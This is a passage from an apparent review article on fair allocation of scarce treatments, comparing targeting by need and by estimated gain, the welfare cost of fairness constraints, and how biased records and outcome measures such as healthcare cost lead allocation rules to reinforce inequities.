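which is largest for the people at greatest risk. If training cut everyone's risk of joblessness by 30%, the gain would be 0.15 in A and 0.21 in B, and ranking by need would create the most jobs. In the actual example, training cuts the risk by 60% for high types in A, 43% for high types in B, 29% for low types in B and 20% for low types in A. Ranking by need therefore loses 30 jobs.

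Need is a good proxy for benefit when the treatment works for almost anyone who would otherwise have the bad outcome. Liu and colleagues compare such a treatment to an umbrella, which keeps you dry if it rains, so you only need a weather forecast to decide whether to carry one. Their example is a programme in Los Angeles that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them a sizeable sum to spend on whatever is most pressing. If the money nearly always prevents homelessness, most of the problem is identifying who would become homeless without it.

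Need is a poor guide to who will benefit when the treatment is too weak for the hardest cases, or when people face different obstacles. A short course may help someone who lacks one qualification but do little for someone who also has no childcare or housing.

An American unemployment insurance programme predicts how long claimants will stay on benefits and requires those at high risk of a long stay to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2003 study by Black and co-authors that improved on earlier predictions by using more characteristics. Even then, predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, a problem that more accurate predictions of need could not have fixed.

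The evidence from Cook County, Illinois, is more mixed. For a time, the county recommended supervised release, in practice electronic monitoring, for defendants whose predicted risk of missing court or committing a new crime was above a threshold. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision prevented somewhat more missed court dates among riskier defendants, so risk partly predicted the effect. But the average effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or Hispanic ones. A single risk threshold would therefore put some people under surveillance for little benefit, while others for whom it would work better go without. Liu and colleagues caution that these estimates are not enough to base policy on. Monitoring also restricts people's liberty, so being high-risk hardly gives a defendant a claim to it as a form of help.

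### Targeting individuals or whole neighbourhoods

Even if need is the criterion, identifying needy individuals may not be worth it, because an institution could instead serve everybody in the neediest places. Using an earlier model, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt found that individual predictions are worthwhile only when inequality between places is low and the budget is large. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, test this for outreach workers in St. Louis, who go door to door telling tenants about help that could prevent an eviction.

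Their measure, the relative efficiency of non-targeting, compares two plans with the same budget:

$$\text{RENT} = \frac{\text{properties with evictions that neighbourhood-wide visits reach}}{\text{properties with evictions that targeted visits reach}}.$$

A RENT value below 1 favours targeting. Going to the next property in a neighbourhood costs 1 unit, and going to another neighbourhood costs more. In simulations, RENT stayed near 1 when the risky properties were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, because visiting every property there reached them anyway. It fell when the risky properties were scattered, provided that the cost of travel between neighbourhoods was low enough and the predictions were accurate enough.

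A model classed 8.5% of about 26,800 residential properties in St. Louis and the surrounding county as high-risk. Over the next three months, evictions occurred at 7.8% of the high-risk properties in the city and 0.8% of the others, compared with 24.7% and 0.5% in the county. The high-risk properties were spread over many neighbourhoods, even though St. Louis is among the most segregated cities in the United States, and targeting them did better than neighbourhood-wide visits in almost every comparison. The exception was in the county, when the budget was small, moving between neighbourhoods cost 50 times as much as moving within one, and workers had to visit the riskiest properties first.

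Mashiat and colleagues assumed that a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30%. On that assumption, visiting every property in three of the county's neighbourhoods would prevent 12 evictions, while targeted visits on the same budget would prevent 67.

That difference is large, but it depends on assuming that a visit prevents the same share of evictions everywhere, so that the tenants who need help most also gain most from it. If tenants with large debts lose their homes despite the visit, the advantage would be smaller. The budget also leaves out the cost of producing the risk scores. The study is good evidence that segregation alone doesn't make individual targeting pointless, but it doesn't test whether the tenants at greatest risk benefit most.

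### The case for ranking by need

The practical argument for assigning treatment by need is that need is easier to estimate than gain. An institution can use the records of untreated people alone to learn who does badly without treatment. To estimate gain, it also needs records of comparable people who were treated.

Finding out who gains more from training can take a much larger sample than finding out who needs more help. Suppose the employment office wants to know whether group B needs more help than group A. With records for 100 untrained people from each group, the 20-point difference in job rates is about three times its standard error. To learn whether low types gain more in B than in A, where the true difference is 10 points, the office needs the job rates of trained and untrained low types in both groups. With 100 people in each of these four categories, the difference is only about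 as large as its standard error. To be as confident as in the first comparison, the office would need about 3,300 people instead of 200.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies* found that imperfect estimates of gain can still be useful. The difficulty of estimating gains is a stronger argument for targeting by need when a programme is small or no experiment exists.

Need can be hard to measure. Many American cities allocated scarce housing support using a vulnerability score from an interview that took about an hour and included sensitive questions about stigmatised risks and personal history. Liu and colleagues report that the score may not have captured how vulnerable some people were, and that evaluations found worse outcomes for certain subpopulations. The organisation that developed the tool eventually announced that cities should phase it out.

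Many people think, on moral rather than statistical grounds, that someone in a worse position has a stronger claim to help, even if the help achieves less. An extra $100 probably also matters more to a family that can't buy food than to one that can, so a programme that measures gains in dollars may undervalue what it does for the poorest. This second argument is about measuring gains correctly, whereas the first would hold even if both families benefited equally.

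However, a strict ranking by need can send treatment to people whom it does not help. Liu and colleagues add that ranking by gain uses resources more efficiently, so a programme could serve more people. An institution can combine the two approaches by multiplying each person's gain by a weight that increases with need. A person who gains nothing then gets no priority, however badly off they are, but a modest gain for someone in great need can outweigh a larger gain for someone in less need.

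If the employment office switches from the best unconstrained rule to the need-based one, group A gets 90 fewer jobs and group B gets 60 more. The switch is worthwhile only if a job for someone in B counts more than 1.5 times as much as a job for someone in A. Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should deliberate openly about such priorities, and that favoring high-risk people needs a moral justification if it is not the efficient choice.

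## What determines how much total benefit is lost?

The price of fairness is the welfare an institution loses by moving from the best unconstrained rule to the best rule that meets a fairness constraint. In the employment office, this loss is 6 jobs under a constraint of equal treatment rates, 7.5 under equal average gains and 27.5 under equal final job rates.

All three figures come from the same calculation. To meet the constraints, the office moves 60, 75 or 275 places from high types in A to low types in B. Each move replaces a gain of 0.30 jobs with a gain of 0.20, a loss of 0.10 jobs.

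More generally, as long as the office still fills each group's places in order of gain,

$$\text{price} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} (a_k - b_k),$$

where $m$ is the number of places moved, $a_k$ is the gain of the $k$-th person to lose a place, and $b_k$ is the gain of the person who gets it instead. If the difference is the same for every move, the price is the number of places moved times that difference.

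### Gains at the margin

The loss depends only on how much the people who lose or get a place would gain from it. If the low types in B gained 0.29 instead of 0.20, equal treatment rates would reduce total benefit by 0.6 jobs, and if they gained only 0.05, the loss would be 15 jobs. The low types in A could gain 0.19 or nothing without changing the loss, because they get no places under either rule.

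The example has only two types in each group, so even the first move loses 0.10 of a job. In a real population, gains usually vary more smoothly. The best unconstrained rule then has the same cut-off in both groups, and the first person to lose a place would have gained only slightly more than the person who gets it.

Suppose each group had 10 people for every percentage point of gain near the cut-off. Moving 60 places from A to B would raise the cut-off by 6 points in A and lower it by 6 points in B. The last move would lose 0.12 of a job, but the average move would lose only 0.06, so the total loss would be 3.6 jobs. Moving 30 places would lose 0.9 of a job, a quarter as much for half as many moves.

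Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation followed this pattern. Nearly balancing the treated and untreated groups lowered average welfare by 0.13, on a scale where the random noise in outcomes has a standard deviation of 1.

### How many places have to move

For treatment rates, the number of places that have to move depends on the gap $d$ and the sizes of the groups, $n_A$ and $n_B$:

$$m = d\,\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}.$$

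Closing a gap of 25 percentage points between groups of 600 and 400 requires moving 60 places from one group to the other. If group B had only 50 of the 1,000 job-seekers, closing the same gap would require moving about 12. Equal treatment for a small minority therefore often loses little total benefit.

Closing a gap in outcomes takes more moves than closing a gap in treatment rates, because each training place narrows the outcome gap only by as much as training helps. Moving one place narrows the gap in treatment rates by about 0.42 points but the gap in final job rates by only 0.1 points. The weaker the treatment, the more places it takes to offset a pre-existing inequality.

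The loss also depends on the total number of places, but it does not always grow as places become scarcer. The table shows how much benefit the office would lose by equalizing treatment rates with different numbers of places. Both losses are relative to the best unconstrained rule, which may use group membership.

| Places | Extra jobs without a constraint | Jobs lost if the rule may use the group | Jobs lost if it may not |
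|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 75 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 300 | 90 | 2 | 27 |
| 400 | 120 | 6 | 36 |
| 500 | 140 | 0 | 35 |
| 700 | 180 | 12 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 210 | 0 | 0 |

With 250 places, the office can train both groups at the same rate and still train only high types. With 500, the best unconstrained rule already trains half of each group. With 700, it trains everyone in B and half of A, so equalizing the rates requires moving places from B to A. With 1,000, everyone gets a place.

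Some constraints reduce total benefit even when places are plentiful. With 1,000 places, requiring equal average gains would still result in 10 fewer jobs, and requiring equal final job rates would result in 105 fewer. The office would have to leave places empty, so the formula for moved places no longer applies.

### Why the blind lottery costs so much

The last column of the table is much higher because a blind rule can equalise treatment rates only by a lottery. With 400 places, the lottery gives A 240 places and B 160 on average, the same split as the group-aware rule. Moving 60 places between the groups accounts for 6 of the 36 lost jobs. The other 30 are lost because the office no longer ranks people by gain within each group. Giving 120 places in A to low types instead of high types loses 24 jobs, and doing the same with 60 places in B loses 6.

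He and Guo (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, made an early attempt to measure how much it helps to let a rule treat groups differently. They fit a decision tree that sorts people by how much they gain from treatment, then choose what share of each group to treat in each branch. Their method maximises the average outcome subject to limits on the number of people treated, the gap between the groups' average outcomes, and the difference between the groups' treatment rates within any branch. If the last limit is zero, people in the same branch have the same chance of treatment whatever their group, so the rule is in effect blind to group.

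In He and Guo's simulated data, two equally large groups have the same outcomes without treatment, but the protected group gains 40% more from it. Under a blind rule, the average gain is always three times the gap in outcomes that the rule creates, so the only blind rule without a gap treats nobody. A rule that could set any treatment rate for each group could reach an average gain of 0.50 with no gap. With places for 80% of people, the best rule with no limit on the gap reaches about 0.58. He and Guo describe giving one group preferential treatment in this way as affirmative action for the protected group, but in this simulation that group ends up ahead, so narrowing the gap means favouring the other group.

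The second test used data on about 2,000 American counties. The treatment was above-median school funding, the outcome was the average test score, and the groups were counties with an above-median or below-median share of Black households. The groups' scores already differed without the extra funding. When only a few counties could be funded and no preference was allowed, some limits on the gap were impossible to meet. Allowing preference made it possible to meet more of these limits and raised average scores when the limits were tight.

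With funding for 40% of counties and a maximum gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, the blind rule favoured counties in California, Texas and Georgia. The rule with preference also chose many in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas. He and Guo report the trade-off as curves and give no single figure for the benefit lost. The results also depend on the assumption that the recorded characteristics explain which counties had more money, which is doubtful for school funding.

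### When the constraint applies to predictions

An institution can also impose fairness on a prediction that it uses to assign treatments. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, simulated the effect of this on unemployment in Switzerland, using the same administrative records from 2003 as Bearth and colleagues. Of the job-seekers in the simulation, 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men stayed unemployed for at least a year after their programme began, or would have begun.

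The simulation has four steps:

1. Estimate how each of six programmes would change each person's risk of long-term unemployment. On average, vocational and computer courses lowered it by about 11 percentage points, while job-search programmes raised it by 3.
2. Predict each person's risk from the records available at registration, with or without a fairness constraint.
3. Rank people by predicted risk. One version, modelled on the employment service in Flanders, puts those at the highest risk first. Another, modelled on an Austrian proposal, starts with people in the middle of the range.
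4. Go down the list and give each person a programme with places left, either the one that would help them most or a random one.

Zezulka and Genin tried two constraints on the predictions, allowing small departures from both. Statistical parity requires the scores to be independent of gender. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who become long-term unemployed, the same share of women and men are classed as high-risk. The constraints worked well by the usual tests. The equal-opportunity version cut the gap in correct high-risk predictions from 17 percentage points to 4, with no loss of accuracy.

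To predict unemployment under a new policy, they combine old outcomes with the new allocation. If $L=1$ means long-term unemployment, the rate in group $s$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(L=1 \mid s) = \sum_{x,t} P(L=1 \mid s,x,t)\;P(x \mid s)\;P_{\text{new}}(T=t \mid s,x).$$

The first two factors come from the records, and the third follows from the priority list. The table shows the percentage of people in long-term unemployment when those at the highest risk choose first and each gets the most helpful programme available.

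| Places and predictions | Everyone | Women | Men | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 41.4 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 |
| Same places, no constraint | 38.6 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 |
| Same places, statistical parity | 38.6 | 40.8 | 36.8 | 3.9 |
| Same places, equal opportunity | 38.6 | 40.9 | 36.8 | 4.1 |
| Five times the places, no constraint | 34.6 | 35.1 | 34.2 | 0.9 |
| Five times the places, statistical parity | 34.5 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 2.6 |
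| Five times the places, equal opportunity | 34.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 3.0 |

Women were at higher risk of long-term unemployment than men, and the unconstrained scores reflected this fairly accurately. The constraints pulled women's scores down towards men's, so women got lower priority and lost places on the effective courses. Women and men then got roughly equal numbers of those places, and their long-term unemployment rates fell by similar amounts, so the gap between them barely changed. With the existing number of places, the equal-opportunity constraint left about 70 more women and about 70 fewer men in long-term unemployment, out of 32,148 people.

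The effect depends on what the office does with the score. If it denied training to high-risk people because it considered them hopeless cases, lowering women's risk scores would help women get training. Zezulka and Genin therefore argue that calling a prediction fair often makes no sense without knowing the policy that uses it.

They also conclude that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall. Their own figures do not support this, since overall long-term unemployment is the same or a tenth of a point lower with the constraints. The constraints moved places from women to men who gained about as much, so almost no total benefit was lost, but this did hinder the narrowing of the gender gap.

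The Austrian ranking produced the same total as the Flemish one and a slightly larger gender gap (3.4 points instead of 3.2 without constraints). Serving the highest-risk people last therefore did not improve efficiency. Assigning each person the best available programme mattered more, lowering the total by about 1.5 points compared with assigning programmes at random.

The simulation assumes that a course works as well with five times as many places, which would be false if trained job-seekers took jobs that others would have got. It also seems to use the same estimated effects to choose programmes and to evaluate the results, which would make the choices look better than they are. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. The direction of the change in the gender gap is easier to trust than its size, because the direction follows from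 women's higher risk and their lower place on the list.

### What the studies measured

The table compares the total benefit with and without the fairness requirement in studies that report both. For some studies, it shows only one of several results.

| Study | Total benefit, without → with | Change | What happened to the disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zezulka and Genin, Swiss job-seekers | Long-term unemployment 38.6% → 38.6% | None | Gender gap rose from 3.2 to 4.1 points |
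| Wang and colleagues, opioid patients | Score about 57 → about 57 | None visible | Decisions that depend on ethnicity fell from 39% to 16% |
| Guo and colleagues, prescription reminders | Response 80% of women and 73% of men → 79% and 75% | Women −1 point, men +2 | Gap fell from 7 to 4 points |
| Bearth and colleagues, Swiss programmes | 17.91 → 17.88 months in work | −0.2% | Cramér's V fell from 0.459 to 0.087 |
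| Chen and colleagues, medical and marketing data | Estimated value of the rule | Under 1% | Gap in treatment below 0.05 with the constraint |
| Kitagawa and Tetenov, job training | $16,670 → $16,489 | −1.1% | Equality-minded welfare rose by $9 |
| Frauen and colleagues, health insurance | 0.137 → 0.130 | −5% | Correlation with gender fell from 0.129 to 0.015 |
| Fan and colleagues, job training | $16,673 → $15,773 | −5.4% | Worst-off quarter's average rose from $453 to $531 |
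| Bian and colleagues, motor insurance | −9.38 → −10.16 | −8% | Unequal treatment fell from 0.33 to 0.03 |
| Viviano and Bradic, entrepreneurship | 0.300 → 0.268 | −11% | Smallest gap in admission rates on the frontier |
| Nabi and colleagues, simulation | 7.2 → 6.1 | −15% | Forbidden effects removed |
| Kim and Zubizarreta, release before trial | Risk of rearrest 0.27 → 0.34 | 26% more risk | Racial disparity fell from 0.32 to 0.09 |
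| Kim and colleagues, power plants | 20% → 30% of the full budget for the same benefit to low-poverty areas | Nearly $5 billion more | Smaller than under the benefit-maximising plan |

The percentages are hard to compare, partly because they have different denominators. In the employment office, 6 jobs are 5% of the extra jobs but 1.1% of all the jobs people find. The $900 lost under Fan and colleagues' rule is 5.4% of average earnings, but roughly two-thirds of the earnings gain from the best linear rule, which Tetenov estimates at $1,408 using the same experiment.

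Bearth and colleagues set no capacity limit. Zezulka and Genin kept the real number of places in their baseline but ranked people by risk, so constraining the risk score did not necessarily reduce total benefit. Neither result shows how much a fairness constraint would reduce total benefit at an office that has few places and ranks people by gain.

Many of the losses are also too small to measure reliably, including those for health insurance and the entrepreneurship programme. Even in the employment office, a trial that randomly assigned half of 1,000 job-seekers to training would estimate the loss from equal treatment rates with a standard error of about 5 jobs, when the true loss is 6. Reducing the standard error to half the loss would take about 2,500 people. A small study can therefore find no detectable loss even when the true loss is large enough to matter to an institution.

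The larger losses also need careful interpretation. For instance, Kim and Zubizarreta put an indirect constraint on estimated gains, which may lose more welfare than necessary.

### Who should set the exchange rate?

An office that gives up 6 jobs to close a 25-point gap in treatment rates values each percentage point at at least 0.24 jobs, and someone has to decide whether closing the gap is worth the lost jobs.

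Counting a job in B as worth more than a job in A would not lead to equal treatment rates. If a job in B is worth less than 1.5 times a job in A, the office should move no places, and if it is worth more than that, B should get every place. Moving exactly 60 places makes sense only to someone who also values equality between the groups for its own sake.

Viviano and Bradic, whose method avoids choosing a rate, leave the question of how to weigh efficiency against fairness for future research.

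*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking the people with a stake in the decision to state the rate. Its example is a programme of free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, where missing a court date can lead to an arrest warrant and jail time. Rides cost less for clients who live near the courthouse, so a rule that maximises attendance per dollar favours them. Vietnamese clients tend to live further away. Assuming that a ride always gets a client to court, the rule would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client on a budget of $80,000.

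The rule that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose maximises

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \sum_g \lambda_g\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[c \mid g] - \mathbb{E}[c]\,\big|,$$

where $r$ is the value of what happens to a client, $c$ is the spending on that client and $g$ is a group. The exchange rate is $\lambda_g$. In one simulation, they counted each court appearance as 1 and set the rate at 0.004. This means that bringing one group's average spending a dollar closer to the overall average is worth 4 missed appearances per 1,000 clients. With one learning method, spending on Vietnamese clients was $2.21 below the $5 average, compared with $3.36 below it when the rate was zero. The researchers chose the rate themselves.

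To find out what rates people would choose, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans, matched to the census by sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about a city with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived further from the courthouse. Each respondent then picked a division of the rides from a chart showing how many people would avoid jail under each option.

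The vast majority of respondents gave up some efficiency to provide more rides for Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half of the rides on average, although Democrats more often went beyond half. Answers varied widely within both parties. The researchers conclude that fixed rules such as equal treatment rates may not reflect what people want. But in a city with equal numbers of Black and white residents, giving each group half of the rides means treating them at equal rates, so the average answer fits such a rule quite well. People may also have chosen an even split simply because it is the obvious compromise. The survey also doesn't show whether the same people would accept the same tradeoff for medical care or training places.

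Chohlas-Wood and colleagues expect some people to be unwilling to say how much racial equality is worth to them. They suggest asking these people to choose between pairs of realistic outcomes and inferring the value from their choices. This may produce more candid answers, but it doesn't determine whose answers should count. Averaging over the public gives little weight to the small group that needs the rides, while surveying only the clients leaves out the taxpayers who fund the rides.

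The respondents also saw the exact consequences of each option. A real public defender would have only estimates, and their uncertainty could be larger than the differences between the options. Where the law forbids using race, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest using geography or income instead, but some rides then go to people outside the intended group, so achieving the same reduction in disparity can reduce total benefit by more.

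## How do biased data make a rule reinforce inequities?

The calculations so far assume that the employment office knows what each group gains from training. Suppose instead that it estimates the gains from old data, which capture only 30% of group B's true gains.

| Group and type | People | True gain | Estimated gain | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 300 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 300 |
| A, low | 300 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |
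| B, high | 100 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B, low | 300 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |

B's high types now rank just below A's low types, so all 400 places go to A. The office creates 100 extra jobs instead of 120, and the gap in job rates, which was 20 points without training, grows to almost 37.

The office will not discover the mistake from its own results. It expected 100 extra jobs and got 100, because its estimates for A were right and it trained nobody else. If a manager proposed moving 100 places from A's low types to B's high types, the office would predict a loss of one job, but the move would add 20. Anyone can see that B gets no places, but people who trust the estimates will think this is justified.

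In this case the office would do better to ignore group membership. Averaged over both groups, the estimated gain is about 0.25 for high types and 0.08 for low types, so a blind rule would train all the high types and create the full 120 jobs. But ignoring group membership is not a reliable protection, because proxies can introduce the same kind of error into a blind rule. The best-known example comes from American medicine.

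### The wrong outcome measure

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm for choosing these patients. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year without using race, and health systems took a high predicted cost to mean a high need for help.

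Cost is a poor measure of need when some people have less access to care. Among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8.

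Of the patients the hospital put forward automatically, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction that swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. No hospital could match that figure in practice, because the simulation used illnesses from the same year the algorithm was predicting. In a more realistic test, they trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, to predict different outcomes. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

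| Outcome that the model predicts | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of outcome almost doubled the Black share, although all three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive and ill patients.

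The algorithm would have passed an ordinary accuracy check because its cost forecasts were about equally good for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity as a reliable measure, because the fault lay in the choice of what to predict.

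Doctors didn't correct much of the bias either. They made the final decision about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that clinicians miss such faults because they see one patient at a time, so they cannot judge whether scores are right across a population.

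The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The original and corrected versions both select patients by need. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the neediest patients benefit most. The correction finds more of the people who are ill, but nobody tested whether they gain more from the programme.

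A bad outcome measure also distorts estimates of gain. If the records capture only a share $r_s$ of the good outcomes in group $s$, an analyst will estimate

$$\hat\tau(x,s) = r_s\,\tau(x,s).$$

Suppose the employment office counts jobs using a national register, and many members of B find work across the border. If the register includes all of A's jobs but only 30% of B's, the office gets the estimates in the first table. A randomised experiment would not correct this, because the register would miss the same share of jobs among trained and untrained members of B. B would also appear to have a job rate of 9% without training instead of 30%, so ranking by need would favour B even more, while ranking by gain would exclude it. If records miss a group's illnesses instead of its jobs, the group looks less needy than it is, and both rankings disadvantage it.

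Health spending is still used as a measure of need. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that payments to Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people, depend on spending patterns that partly reflect poor access to care. A newer paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, supports the 2019 diagnosis. It compares outcome measures using a statistic based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, this statistic differed markedly between Black and White patients when the model predicted total cost, but not detectably when it predicted active chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients, so a better outcome measure may not be enough for them.

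Section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, adopted in 2024, forbids health providers from discriminating through tools that support patient care decisions. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so it would probably fall under this duty. But a hospital that examined only the inputs would have missed the fault, which was in the outcome the algorithm predicted.

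Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, though a reorganisation of the Department of Health and Human Services and changed priorities had made enforcement uncertain. In October 2025 a court struck down some of the 2024 regulations, but only as far as they concerned gender identity. The department confirmed in June 2026 that the rest remain in force. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) warns that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are developing the governance needed to detect inequity, while the government narrows federal requirements.

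### Biased past decisions

Even with a perfect register, the estimates can be wrong if caseworkers chose trainees for unrecorded reasons, which violates unconfoundedness. Suppose everyone of the same type and group gains the same amount. Comparing trained with untrained people then gives

$$\hat\tau = \tau + \mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid T=0].$$

The last two terms are the chances of finding a job without training, first for the people the caseworkers chose and then for those they did not choose.

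Suppose half the people of each type are motivated. Without training, their chance of a job is 0.20 above their group's average, and the others' chance is 0.20 below it. In A, caseworkers saw the course as an opportunity and offered it to three-quarters of the motivated people and a quarter of the others. In B, they saw it as a last resort for hopeless cases and did the reverse. Estimated gains are then 0.20 too high for everyone in A and 0.20 too low for everyone in B. A's low types appear to gain 0.30 and B's high types 0.10, when their true gains are 0.10 and 0.30.

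Prejudice can also bias estimates in the opposite direction, or not at all. If caseworkers turned away most members of B at random, there would be few trained members of B to learn from, but the comparison would not be biased. If they demanded more motivation from B than from A, B's trainees would be unusually motivated, and the course would seem to help B more than it does. A rule learned from those data would favour B, the group that was discriminated against, and could waste places on people who gain little.

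Some of the discrimination in medical records came from an official formula. Clinicians in the United Kingdom used to adjust estimates of kidney function for ethnicity. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* notes that such adjustments may change the results for Black patients and affect who is referred to specialists or qualifies for a transplant. If the adjustment makes a patient's kidneys look healthier than they are, a rule that gives the same treatment to everyone with the same recorded kidney function will treat that patient too late. Analysts who know the formula can at least reverse the adjustment.

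Adjusting for recorded data cannot correct for a doctor's unrecorded impression. *Bias in medical AI* points out that a recorded diagnosis often reflects a single clinician's subjective decision, and Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients differently, including their tolerance for pain. A doctor who underrates a patient's pain may both withhold treatment and record a milder complaint, so the bias can affect both the treatment data and the patient's recorded characteristics.

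Social programmes also mix written and unwritten criteria. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe past decisions as combining institutional policy, priority categories and human discretion. In American housing programmes, for instance, priority for vouchers has depended on health needs, local ties and traditional ideas about who deserves help. An analyst can look up the official categories, but can only guess how officials used their discretion.

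Decisions by people outside the institution can also lead a rule to reinforce inequities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how Austria's public employment service scored job-seekers by their prospects. Women, older people and disabled people systematically got lower scores, which reduced their access to support. The scores could still have been accurate, because if employers discriminate against disabled applicants, those applicants do have worse prospects. The harm comes from treating poor prospects as a reason to offer less help, without considering how much the help would achieve.

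### Unequal treatment under the same name

B's estimated gains could also be low because its trainees got a worse course. Suppose A's trainees went to a good provider, and B's went to one whose course was only 30% as effective. The office records both groups as "trained". Its estimates for B are again 0.09 and 0.06, even if it has recorded every job correctly.

Randomisation would not solve this problem either. If the office had used a lottery to decide which members of B went to the poor provider, it would have measured the effect of the poor course accurately. The error comes from assuming that the good course would have the same effect.

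Medical records can hide such differences. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. A dataset might list both kinds of appointment only as a visit to a doctor. A rule learned mainly from visits to White doctors would then underestimate how much a visit can benefit Black patients.

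The office should correct B's estimates if B's trainees will now go to the good provider, because the old estimates are then wrong for this decision. If they will still go to the poor one, a high type in B will gain only 0.09, and it would make more sense to improve the course than to adjust the estimates.

### Too few records

Even correct data can disadvantage a group that makes up a small part of them. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of an Indiana hospital with 16,195 White patients, 1,554 African-American patients and 198 others. All else being equal, the standard error of an estimated average is about three times as large for the African-American patients as for the White patients. It is nine times as large for the other 198, who may belong to several groups with different needs.

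Other features of medical data make the problem worse. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that electronic records may contain missing or incorrect information about race and ethnicity, so analysts may not know how many patients in their data belong to each group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* found that low-risk Black patients were more varied than low-risk White patients, so describing them equally well probably takes more records. Runquist finds that bias against Black patients has been studied in the most depth and that there are gaps in the evidence for other groups.

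Noise alone can favour a small group as easily as harm it, since estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. It systematically disadvantages the group when the decision-maker is cautious. Suppose the office used to train a random half of group A but only a random tenth of group B, and its estimates happen to be exactly right. To be safe, it ranks people by the estimated gain minus two standard errors.

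| Group and type | Trained in the past | Estimated gain | Standard error | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 150 of 300 | 0.30 | 0.052 | 0.20 |
| B, low | 30 of 300 | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| A, low | 150 of 300 | 0.10 | 0.057 | −0.01 |
| B, high | 10 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.162 | −0.02 |

B's high types gain as much as anyone, but they come last because the office has trained only ten of them. The last 100 places go to B's low types, and the office creates 110 jobs instead of 120.

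A simple rule can fail a minority even when the estimates are precise. Suppose a treatment helps only young people in group A and old people in group B. Group A makes up 90% of the population, and half of each group is young. If the rule can use only age, it does best by treating the young. Nine out of ten people treated will benefit, but in group B the rule treats the young, who don't benefit, and leaves out the old, who would. More data would not change this, because treating the young would still help the most people. Basing the rule on both age and group membership would solve the problem where the law allows it.

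### Feedback

If the employment office gives B no places, it gets no new evidence about B, so its estimates for B will stay low however often it updates them. A lender has the same problem because it can observe repayment only among people who get a loan.

In policing, feedback can create misleading data. Baumann cites an investigation of crime-prediction software that disproportionately sent police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Police are likely to record more crime where they patrol more, which seems to confirm the prediction.

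One remedy is to make some decisions at random. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues cite 2019 work showing that rules with a fixed cut-off need this kind of exploration to learn from biased data. But a hospital cannot ethically send patients home at random to see who falls ill again. In their November 2026 study, the researchers investigate whether ordinary fluctuations in patient numbers could provide the missing information instead.

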